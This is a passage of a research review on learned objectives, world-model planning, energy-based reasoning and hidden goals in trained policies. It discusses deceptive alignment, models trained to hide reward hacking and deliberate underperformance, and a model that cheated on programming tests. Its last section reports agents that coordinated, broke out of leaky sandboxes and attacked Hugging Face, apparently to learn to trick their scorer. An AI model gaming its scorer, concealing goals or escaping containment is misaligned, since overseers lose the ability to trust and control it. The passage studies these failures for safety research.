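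A simple formula could recover the dot's position from LeWorldModel's representation almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996, so missing position information doesn't explain its weaker planning. The correlation was the same for PLDM, an earlier JEPA that planned better in these rooms. Terver and colleagues likewise found that a model can accurately predict the effects of a long series of actions and still fail at planning.

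Their best design solved 79 percent of problems in a simulated room with a wall and 70 percent of block-pushing problems, compared with 64 and 66 percent for DINO-WM. Performance improved when the system received the robot's joint positions as well as the image. Larger networks helped with real robot data but not in the simulations. After training on real robot video, the design reached the target in only 25 percent of trials in a simulated kitchen and placed an object correctly in only 31 percent.

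Larger gains have come from adding a trained network that proposes plans. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to predict outcomes and to generate likely actions, so the planner only has to compare sensible candidates. They report success rates of 89.7 percent on tasks involving contact with objects, up from 28.6 percent for earlier JEPA planners, and 46.2 percent on longer tasks, up from 10.9 percent. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) ran a small test on 16 block-pushing problems. LePlanner, a trained network that revises its plan three times, solved all 16 with under six seconds of computation in total. Gradient descent solved seven, and the cross-entropy method with a reduced budget solved two.

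These networks weaken the claim that the objective is complete, because the written cost function is only used to choose among the options they propose. The networks that preselect moves in chess programs have the same effect. Octo's training also shapes its movements in this way, but Octo has no cost function that could be used to reject them.

### When more search makes a plan worse

*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured it in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by carrying out the planner's current best plan after every round of the search, instead of only at the end.

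Their clearest case is DINO-WM in a simulated room divided by a wall, where an agent has to pass through a door. The planner used the cross-entropy method on 148 problems. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56 percent of them. After 30 rounds, the standard number, they solved 39 percent, and after 60 rounds only 28 percent. The predicted cost fell throughout. The final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in the 30 rounds.

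The researchers traced the failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned both, so it predicted half the true change in position for each action. A long enough search found oversized actions that reached the goal in the model's predictions but left the real agent on the wrong side of the wall. The mistake had gone unnoticed because the model passed the usual test of prediction accuracy.

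On the wall task, the predicted cost was also no better than chance at distinguishing the failing plans from successful ones. With one exception, the failing plans' predicted final states were as close to the training images as real final states were. A guardrail cost that scores predicted states, as in LeCun's design, could therefore miss such plans too.

Exploitation was common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent, including two where it failed on none.

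Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar pattern with gradient descent, in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. They measured how far the robot actually ended up from its current subgoal. This error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps, but was 23.4 after 90. Over the same 90 steps, the gap between the actual and predicted error almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

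They then tested whether the world model could pick the best of eight plans. It succeeded 27 percent of the time with recorded actions, but only 12 percent of the time with plans that the search had already optimized, which is no better than guessing. The network was therefore useful for choosing among ordinary plans but not among plans optimized against it, which is another example of Goodhart's law, with the world model as the measure.

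Some of the other evidence is weaker. When Chen increased the number of search steps at a single decision, successes fell from nine to eight to seven out of 16, but all of the change came from one of the eight scenes. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested for the effect and did not find it. All of its planners overestimated their future reward by about the same amount, and its main gradient-based planner showed no sign of exploiting the model more than random sampling did.

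### What reduces exploitation

An early remedy was to train several world models instead of one. In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), which plans with the cross-entropy method and averages each plan's predicted result over a group of networks. Networks trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions where the data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so averaging reduces the influence of an error in any one network. Later methods also penalize plans for which the predictions differ, which steers the planner away from unfamiliar situations.

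Tian and colleagues compared such a penalty with other remedies. The table gives the share of problems that the final plan solved, when the agent carried out one plan without replanning:

| Remedy | Room with a wall | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% |
| Three times as many candidate plans | 45% | 59% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% |
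| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – |
| Penalize plans that contradict their own predictions | 76% | 79% |
| Correct the position labels and retrain | 82% | – |

The paper's own method, the *round-trip check*, penalizes contradictions. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates which action would lead from the first to the second. If the plan contains a different action, its cost goes up. In the room with the wall, the world model would predict a short movement for an oversized action, so the network would infer a smaller action than the one in the plan. The check adds at most about 3 percent to the planning time and leaves the world model unchanged.

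The disagreement penalty probably helped less on the wall task because its predictors shared the fault. Four of the five were retrained copies, and networks trained on the same wrong labels can agree on a wrong answer. Limiting the actions fails because it still allows sequences of ordinary actions that the model mispredicts. Most of the bad plans in the cube task were of this kind, since only 3 percent of the planned actions were outside the normal range.

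Correcting the data worked best, but someone had to find the error first. Retraining alone achieved little. On 50 of the problems, extra training reached 42 percent with the original labels and 84 percent with corrected ones. A more general approach is to train the world model on misleading plans, so that it learns what really happens when a robot follows them. Tian and colleagues cite work by Agrawal and colleagues, including LeCun, that retrained a world model on synthetic and deliberately perturbed trajectories, but they do not include this method in their comparison.

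Replanning also hides much of the problem. In the wall task, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54 percent of the problems and a second plan raised this to 88 percent. With replanning, the round-trip check made almost no difference to the final result in that task, but it still raised success from 70 to 81 percent in the cube task. Replanning works well when the first failure does no damage, as in a simulated room, but it can't undo a spill or an injury. The failure rate of the first plan is therefore the more relevant figure for safety.

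Shorter horizons give errors less time to accumulate, but the benefit can be small. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, the overestimate of future reward was about 2.1 with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.5 with 30. Most of the overestimate came from estimating what would happen after the horizon, which every plan needed. A short horizon also leaves more work to people, who supplied V-JEPA 2-AC with pictures of intermediate goals.

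Liu and colleagues instead limit the search to plans proposed by a network, which they train to produce plans that resemble recorded ones. They use the world model only to choose among these proposals. This is best-of-n selection with the trained network as the base distribution. In the maze, picking the best of 100 proposals left an average error of 20.2, lower than gradient descent achieved after any number of steps they measured.

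### Changing the objective without retraining

Each new goal picture is a new objective, so all these experiments test whether the objective can be changed, and the results are good. V-JEPA 2-AC performed all its tasks with the same weights and switched objectives twice during each pick-and-place. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls this transfer across tasks without retraining a main advantage of a reusable world model. But Octo can also take a new goal picture, so the advantage is clearer for goals that people can add as formulas than for goals they can photograph.

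The round-trip check shows that people can add such a formula to a finished system and get the intended effect, but the effect depends on the task. Among the planners that rarely exploited their model, the check produced no significant gains, and in one block-pushing test success fell from 67 to 52 percent. The added term competes with the task, as a guardrail penalty does. Performance also depends on how distance is measured. Terver and colleagues found that squared differences worked better than absolute ones with every planner and model they tried, although both express the same goal.

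Limits on the robot's commands are easy to enforce, because the planner can sample only commands that satisfy them. Assran and colleagues capped each movement at about 13 centimetres this way, since the model was less accurate for large movements. Limits on what happens to the cup are much harder to enforce, because the planner can only check them against its predictions.

None of the experiments with V-JEPA 2-AC or LeWorldModel adds a limit of this second kind, such as keeping the cup upright, and counts how often the robot breaks it. The nearest evidence comes from other systems. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* tests planners with a learned model at several safety margins and still records violations with margins of 0.1 or more, about two thirds of them in the first 300 steps of an episode. The latent safety filter for the bag of Skittles reduced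 spills but did not eliminate them.

A planner can enforce a limit on a quantity only if the model's representation contains that quantity, and a JEPA's may not. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still leave out physical information needed for planning. It proposes also training the system to output chosen physical quantities, which a planner can then use to take explicit rules into account. LeCun suggested much the same in his original proposal.

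### Short tasks and picture goals

The tasks in these experiments are short, and most have a solution close to something in the training data. Maes and colleagues take the starting point and the goal from the same recording, usually 25 time steps apart, and allow 50 steps to get from one to the other, so the goal is always reachable. Fu and colleagues place the goal 100 steps away in their longer tests, and even their much improved system fails more than half of these tests. None of the experiments requires an agent to find its own subgoals and respect its guardrails for hours, as the trip to Paris does.

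A picture is also an imprecise way to state a goal. A photograph of a cup on the right of a table also shows the arm's position, the lighting and everything else on the table, and doesn't indicate which of these matter. In one of Chen's block-pushing tests, the block ended at an acceptable angle, but the trial counted as a failure because the goal also specified where the pusher should be.

The distance between representations then weighs all these details in a way that nobody chose. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that this distance may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal. Terver and colleagues saw this in a simulated arm that used only images. The arm got near its target, then moved back and forth because the last small displacement hardly changed the representation. Maes and colleagues found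 that a cube's orientation was hard to recover from the representations of all three JEPA planners they examined.

These objectives therefore do poorly on the readability test from the first section. Suppose the goal picture shows an upright cup on the right of the table. One plan leaves the cup upright on the left, and another leaves it on the right but lying on its side. Someone with the picture and the formula for squared distance can't tell which outcome has the lower cost without running the encoder on both.

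## Experiments on energy-based reasoning

A learned objective is easier to evaluate on puzzles than in robotics, where nobody can say exactly how far apart two camera images should be. Researchers can check a finished Sudoku against the rules and count how often the answer with the lowest learned energy is correct. Text allows a similar test because researchers know which word actually came next.

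### Energy-Based Transformers and ordinary ones

Gladstone and colleagues trained Energy-Based Transformers with up to 800 million weights on a text collection of about 100 billion tokens, and compared them with ordinary transformers. Their main finding was that the energy-based models improved up to 35 percent faster as they added data or layers. The advantage was slight when they increased the number of weights or the amount of computation.

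The Energy-Based Transformer improves faster than an ordinary transformer but can still be worse at the sizes tested. In one pair with identical training setups, it had a perplexity of 33.4 on the kind of text it was trained on, compared with 31.4 for the ordinary transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The Energy-Based Transformer did better on three of four other text collections. For example, its perplexity on school maths problems was 43.3, against 49.6 for the ordinary transformer. This suggests that it may cope better with unfamiliar text.

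The prediction that these models would overtake ordinary ones at full size is an extrapolation. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that modern foundation models are about 1,000 times as large as theirs and are trained on about 1,000 times as much data. They base this estimate on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so the gap to the frontier models of 2026 is probably wider. Their largest experiment took about 1,300 GPU-hours, or less than eight weeks on a single chip.

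Training also takes more computation. An ordinary transformer with N weights needs about 2N operations per token to make a prediction and 4N to calculate how to adjust the weights, or 6N in total. A search step in an Energy-Based Transformer adds another 4N, because training has to differentiate through a slope. The network also processes the real text and its own predictions side by side, which doubles the total to 20N for one search step. Two search steps take 40N, almost seven times as much as the ordinary transformer. The energy-based model therefore starts further behind the ordinary transformer when both use the same amount of computation than when both use the same amount of data.

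An energy-based model can use extra computation at run time. Taking more search steps and keeping the candidate with the lowest energy improved the perplexity of models with fewer than 50 million weights by up to 29 percent. The gains were largest on the text that differed most from the training data. An ordinary transformer can't spend more computation on a single token, but it can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, as most recent language models do on hard problems. The models in this experiment were too small to benefit from written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which use of computation is better.

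The benefit of choosing by energy grew with training, from 4–8 percent to 10–14 percent. However, Gladstone and colleagues saw this growth on only one of their benchmarks, which tests closing nested brackets correctly.

### Eight queens from one row

Energies can be added, which lets people combine requirements that a system learned separately. In a simple example from Dai and Du, one energy is 0 for answers that meet requirement A and 100 for all others, and a second energy does the same for requirement B. Their sum is 0 only for answers that meet both requirements and at least 100 for the rest.

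Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, used this to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another:

1. They trained a network on the eight rows of a single solved board, so that it gives low energy to a row with exactly one queen.
2. To solve a whole board, they applied the same network to every row, column and diagonal, and added up the energies.
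3. They started from up to 1,024 random boards, with a number on each square instead of a queen. At each step, they copied boards with low energy in place of those with high energy, added some noise and moved every board downhill.
4. They converted the numbers into queens by placing one queen at a time until the next would cause a conflict.

They used the same method on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to set variables to true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and at least one of them must hold. The network learned to satisfy single clauses, and the full puzzle was again a sum. The table shows how many of 100 attempts were completely correct:

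| Boards or assignments searched in parallel | Eight queens | 3-SAT, 20 variables and 91 clauses | 3-SAT, 50 variables and 218 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 30 | 2 |
| 64 | 34 | 70 | 7 |
| 128 | 87 | 78 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 97 | 91 | 43 |

The best competing neural networks solved 41, 58 and 37. The results are impressive for a method that learned the queens puzzle from one board, although a short conventional program solves it every time.

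Success fell by more than half on the larger logic puzzles, even though the answers still satisfied 99.63 percent of clauses, compared with 99.85 percent on the smaller puzzles. The larger puzzles had 2.4 times as many clauses, and each clause, which is a soft constraint, was about 2.5 times as likely to fail. If clauses failed independently at these rates, 87 percent of the smaller puzzles and 45 percent of the larger ones would have every clause satisfied, which is close to what Oarga and Du measured. The extra clauses alone, at the lower failure rate, would have reduced success only to 72 percent.

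### What this suggests about guardrails

The queens experiment is the closest available test of adding a guardrail cost to an objective. It shows that a term learned on its own can be added to others and affect the answer immediately, without the need to train a network on whole boards.

But one board can satisfy all the rules of a puzzle, and if the energies are accurate, that board has the lowest total energy whatever the weights. A guardrail matters only when breaking it would lower the task cost, and then the result depends on the weights. The terms in the queens puzzle also shared a scale because they came from one network, while a task cost and a guardrail trained separately would not share one.

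On the smaller logic puzzles, the sum of separately trained energy terms solved 57 out of 100. Combining many energies can create low-energy points at invalid answers, and Oarga and Du reached 91 only after training the sum further on complete solutions. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be examples of complete, safe behaviour in the new task, which designers may not have.

The method also relied on an explicit rule. In step 4, the program stops before it places a queen that would attack another, so the three failed boards had seven queens each and no conflicts. The energy only made it likely that all eight would fit. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, the method made many errors. In one set of graphs with about 200 connections, an average of 29 joined two points of the same colour, compared with 54 for the best competing network.

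### False low points

A search over a sum of energies can get stuck at a wrong answer even if the sum's lowest point is correct. For example, the earlier energy for the square roots of 4 can be changed to favor the positive root by adding a second term, which gives (y² − 4)² + (y − 2)². The total is zero at 2 and positive everywhere else, but a search that starts at −1 settles near −1.71, which is neither a square root of 4 nor positive. The energy there is about 14.9. Here, more than doubling the weight of the second term removes this local minimum, but nobody can work out such a weight by hand for a large network.

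Better search methods can escape many of these traps. On a smaller puzzle with four queens, Langevin sampling found a correct board in 5 of 100 attempts. The method that copies low-energy boards succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, using only eight boards at a time.

In *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026) instead remove the traps by restricting the network so that each energy is *convex*, or bowl-shaped. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so any point where the search can settle has the lowest energy. They report that this method matches or improves on Oarga and Du's approach with a simpler search.

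Requiring the energy to be convex brings back the problem of averaging, though. A convex energy that is equally low at 2 and −2 must be at least as low at 0. In the queens puzzle, the average of two solved boards is a board with half-queens, and its energy can't exceed the higher of the two solutions' energies. The system therefore adds a small random tilt to break ties, then puts a queen on the square with the largest number in each row.

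Roketlishvili and colleagues prove that the rounded answer is valid if the search gets close enough to the minimum energy. How close it must get depends on a margin, the gap between the minimum energy and the lowest energy at which rounding can produce an invalid board. This margin can be zero, in which case even a perfect search may return an invalid board. They don't claim that an efficient method can guarantee a useful margin for every puzzle, since such a method would solve a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

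### Reasoners with and without an energy

A *recurrent reasoner* solves a puzzle by applying the same small network again and again to its own internal state. Most have no energy function, and the network simply outputs the next state. Chen and colleagues built one in which the network computes an energy and each new state is a step downhill. They trained it on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, along with a thousand rearranged copies of each, and tested it on 422,786 others. They also trained it on 1,000 mazes. The results for the other systems, none of which has an energy function, come from those systems' own papers:

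| Reasoner | Weights | Sudoku, one attempt | Sudoku, best of several | Mazes, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | – | 85.3% |
| EqR | 5–7 million | 93.0% | 99.8% (128 attempts) | – |
| Looped Flows | 5–7 million | 97.9% | 99.3% (5 attempts) | 86.7% |
| With an energy | 1.8 million | 99.4% | 99.9% (5 attempts) | 87.4% |

On Sudoku, the energy-based reasoner was the most accurate and the smallest. It needed up to 345 times less computation per puzzle than EqR for about the same accuracy, partly because it stops when the slope is nearly zero. On mazes, its lead over Looped Flows was smaller than the variation between training runs.

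To isolate the effect of the energy, Chen and colleagues replaced the downhill steps with a network that outputs the next state directly, and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Accuracy on Sudoku fell from 99.0 to 60.1 percent. This comparison overstates the energy's effect, since they had designed the rest of the system around an energy, and TRM reaches 87.4 percent without one. Accuracy fell even more, to 45.3 percent, when they kept the energy but stopped training the system to settle only on correct answers, so an energy function alone doesn't explain the 99.0 percent accuracy.

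These experiments used only structured puzzles, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for larger models and more general problems. Independent replication would help, because Yilun Du of Harvard co-wrote this paper and the papers on Energy-Based Transformers and the queens puzzle.

### Sensitivity to the size of the steps

On the bracket test, Gladstone and colleagues found that taking extra steps and choosing the lowest-energy prediction improved perplexity by 18.7 percent when the model was trained with random step sizes, but by only 0.2 percent when it was trained with a fixed step size. They also report that poorly chosen step sizes often made training unstable.

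The recurrent reasoner was more robust. Training it with a fixed step size lowered its Sudoku accuracy only from 99.0 to 97.6 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that similar settings worked across their puzzles.

### Whether a low energy means a correct answer

Choosing the lowest-energy answer from five attempts reduced the recurrent reasoner's error rate on Sudoku from 0.59 to 0.10 percent. On mazes, where any shortest path counted as correct, the error rate fell only from 5.9 to 5.2 percent. Either the five attempts often failed on the same mazes, or a wrong answer often had lower energy than a correct one.

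An earlier version of the maze system wrongly gave longer paths lower energy. The energy was a sum of one term for each square, and the network had learned negative terms for squares on the path. If each square on the path contributed −1, for example, a detour of 120 squares would have an energy of −120 and a direct route of 111 squares would have an energy of −111. Chen and colleagues fixed this by requiring every term to be positive or zero.

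The readable objective helped the researchers find this error, because they could see which squares lowered the energy and knew that a longer path should not score better. How readable an objective is depends heavily on its design. The error would have been much harder to find in a network that returned a single number for the whole maze, or in a task where people don't know which answer is better.

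It is less clear whether high energy reliably marks unfamiliar inputs. Gladstone and colleagues found higher energy for random text than for familiar text, but they compared only one piece of each. A warning system needs a threshold, and two examples are too few to show how often it would miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm. Malloy and colleagues use a model with 191 million weights and treat a question as easy if its energy quickly falls to a low, flat minimum, but a system can also reach such a minimum at a wrong answer.

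In all of these systems, the search has already lowered the energy as far as it could, so a low value partly reflects the effort of the search and is not an independent check. Extra candidates caused a problem in Energy-Based Transformers trained on little text. That problem hardly appeared on Sudoku with up to eight attempts, but it could return with a longer search or a less accurate energy.

The energy is therefore useful for choosing between answers to a familiar kind of question, but it isn't enough on its own to establish that an answer is correct or safe. Researchers needed the correct solutions to confirm that it works for Sudoku. A guardrail energy for something like deception would need a similar test, but the correct answers are much harder to obtain.

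## Experiments and incidents that bear on goals inside trained policies

An energy-based model returns a number for any answer people want to check. A trained policy has no such number for its goal, so people have to infer the goal from its behaviour or from activity inside the network.

### A search that nobody programmed

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", and the network sits below another optimizer, the training process. Programmers write the *base objective* that training uses, such as the reward in a game. The network's own search would use a *mesa-objective*, an unprogrammed criterion that happened to give good results in training.

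Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward. If a later maze has blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will use its skill to reach the red objects instead of a door.

A worse case is *deceptive alignment*, in which the network infers the base objective and pursues it only as a means to another goal. Good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence about the network's goal.

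They warned that a trained network can pursue the wrong goal and that it can search. Later experiments have mostly tested these two claims separately.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to play it. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

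The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

The success rate alone could have hidden the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 percent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

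More varied training largely fixed this case. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But designers can vary the coin's position only if they suspect that position matters. Varied training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

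In another maze, researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not determined whether it should pursue the colour or the shape.

### Why reading the reward was not enough

The reward in CoinRun passes the readability test from the first section because anyone can see that a level where the agent gets the coin scores higher than one where it doesn't. But getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all earned the same 10 points in every training level, so the reward didn't favor the first over the other two. The reward also stopped affecting the agent's choices once training ended. Someone who had read the reward would wrongly expect the agent to go back for a coin it had missed.

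Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which of the other two goals fitted better. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, so "move right" was the better description.

The system also contained a second network, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. Training on a single line of readable reward had given the two networks different aims, neither of which was to get the coin.

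The critic's mistake also matters for planners, because LeCun's design uses a trained critic to score what happens beyond the planning horizon. A planner with an accurate world model and a horizon that reached the coin would use the written reward and go to the coin. If the coin were beyond the horizon, the planner would depend on the critic, and a critic trained on these levels would send it to the wall.

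Langosco and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run to the right out of habit, without searching for anything.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in world model or planner. It plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Each of the three main layers in the agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

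Agents of this type play better if they have extra time before they move, which suggests planning. But behaviour can't settle the matter, since the water tank's stored rules produced the same moves as its searching controller. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network:

1. They guessed what a plan would have to contain. For each square, this was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".
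2. They recorded 3,000 games and trained *linear probes* to predict these directions. A probe of this kind computes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.
3. They drew the predictions on the board as arrows and watched them change as the network ran.
4. They altered the numbers to see whether the agent would follow a different plan.

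The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that received only the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

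For the last step, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. The agent normally takes the short way. To make it take the long way, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Adding random numbers of similar size worked in only 28 to 34 percent of attempts for walking and 4 to 32 percent for pushing.

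This is good evidence that a network can learn to search without anyone programming it to, but weaker evidence for a mesa-objective. The probes found the moves the agent planned but not the criterion it used to choose between plans, and the interventions changed its route on a particular board but not its goal.

The method also requires researchers to guess what the network represents, which is much easier for a grid game than for a language model. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

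Some researchers describe even ordinary transformers as optimizers. A transformer combines information from different words through an operation called *attention*. In *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) prove that attention can be equivalent to one step of gradient descent on an energy function, which depends on the distances between the vectors representing words. The proof assumes that these vectors all have the same length, and it ties together weights that real models usually learn separately. Even where the proof applies, it describes how the network processes text and is not evidence that the network has a goal in the world.

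### A theorem about world models

Planning requires a way to predict the results of actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned to make such predictions, even if nobody gave it a world model. Their agent receives a goal and returns actions. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and every state can lead to every other.
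- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- For every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. The agent's policy then contains enough information to estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

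Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.5. If an agent can handle goals with 101 parts and succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent, its policy determines this probability to within 0.075. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is still at most 0.1. For an agent that can handle only two-part goals, the bound is too loose to be useful.

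The proof extracts the estimate by making the agent choose between two goals that can't both be met. For example, the agent might have to choose between aiming for the door to open more than 30 times in 100 pulls and aiming for at most 30. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we raise the threshold until its choice changes, we learn roughly how often the door opens.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the third assumption, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

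The theorem doesn't cover agents that only pursue immediate results. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which can control the temperature without predicting anything. Nayebi also extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and perform well on average rather than on every goal. These agents must retain the information they need to predict which results of their actions are more likely, but observers may not be able to recover the hidden rules of the environment.

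These results make it harder to argue that only planners have world models. As Richens and colleagues point out, they don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The method also requires people to choose the agent's goals, so it can't find a goal that people don't know about. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a separate problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. According to Richens and colleagues, we can fully determine the reward behind even a perfect policy only if we know how the policy behaves in several environments. In CoinRun, researchers couldn't distinguish the possible goals using the training levels, so they had to move the coin and open the wall.

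### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well people find hidden goals by planting one in a model and asking investigators to look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues contrast this result with another audit, in which access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

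People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, defending Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and taught the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right.

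| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

The honesty changes did harm partly because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models. With one such tool, the investigator discovered a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one. But these tools slightly worsened results on models trained more strongly against confessing.

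The average success rate across all the tools depended heavily on how the models were trained. It was 51 percent for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and 22 percent for the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

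Evidence was often easier to find than to interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that did nothing but produce the expected test results. A tool showed that the model's internal activity was related to programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions and missed the cheating.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a more capable investigator might do better. But the test was also easier in some ways, because the investigator was told that there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise by themselves. Many of the 14 are habits rather than goals, so the success rates may be a poor guide to how often an investigator would detect a long-term aim that seldom affects what a model writes.

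### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Investigators then had to work out what the agents were aiming for, since nobody had planted a goal in them.

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies them as two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 700 agents had coordinated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

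In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to a test. The August investigation suggested a different aim. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents were trying to learn how to trick the automated system that scored their answers, and the attack became part of that research. A break-in is consistent with both aims, and investigators had no written objective to check.

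They relied instead on transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. There were far too many to read by hand, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. According to the report, as quoted by Mother Jones, the team noticed no lies in this analysis but was "not confident" that it would have detected any. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

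LeCun told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He called the incidents "totally preventable".

LeCun has a good case about the sandboxes, because secure containment doesn't depend on knowing an agent's goals. A refinery's shutdown system works on the same principle. What the agents had been "asked to do" is less clear. OpenAI asked them to solve cybersecurity problems, some impossible, and not to attack another company. If he means that they were pursuing a high score, the fault was in the objective, and a planner with the same score as its task cost could behave just as badly unless a guardrail stopped it.

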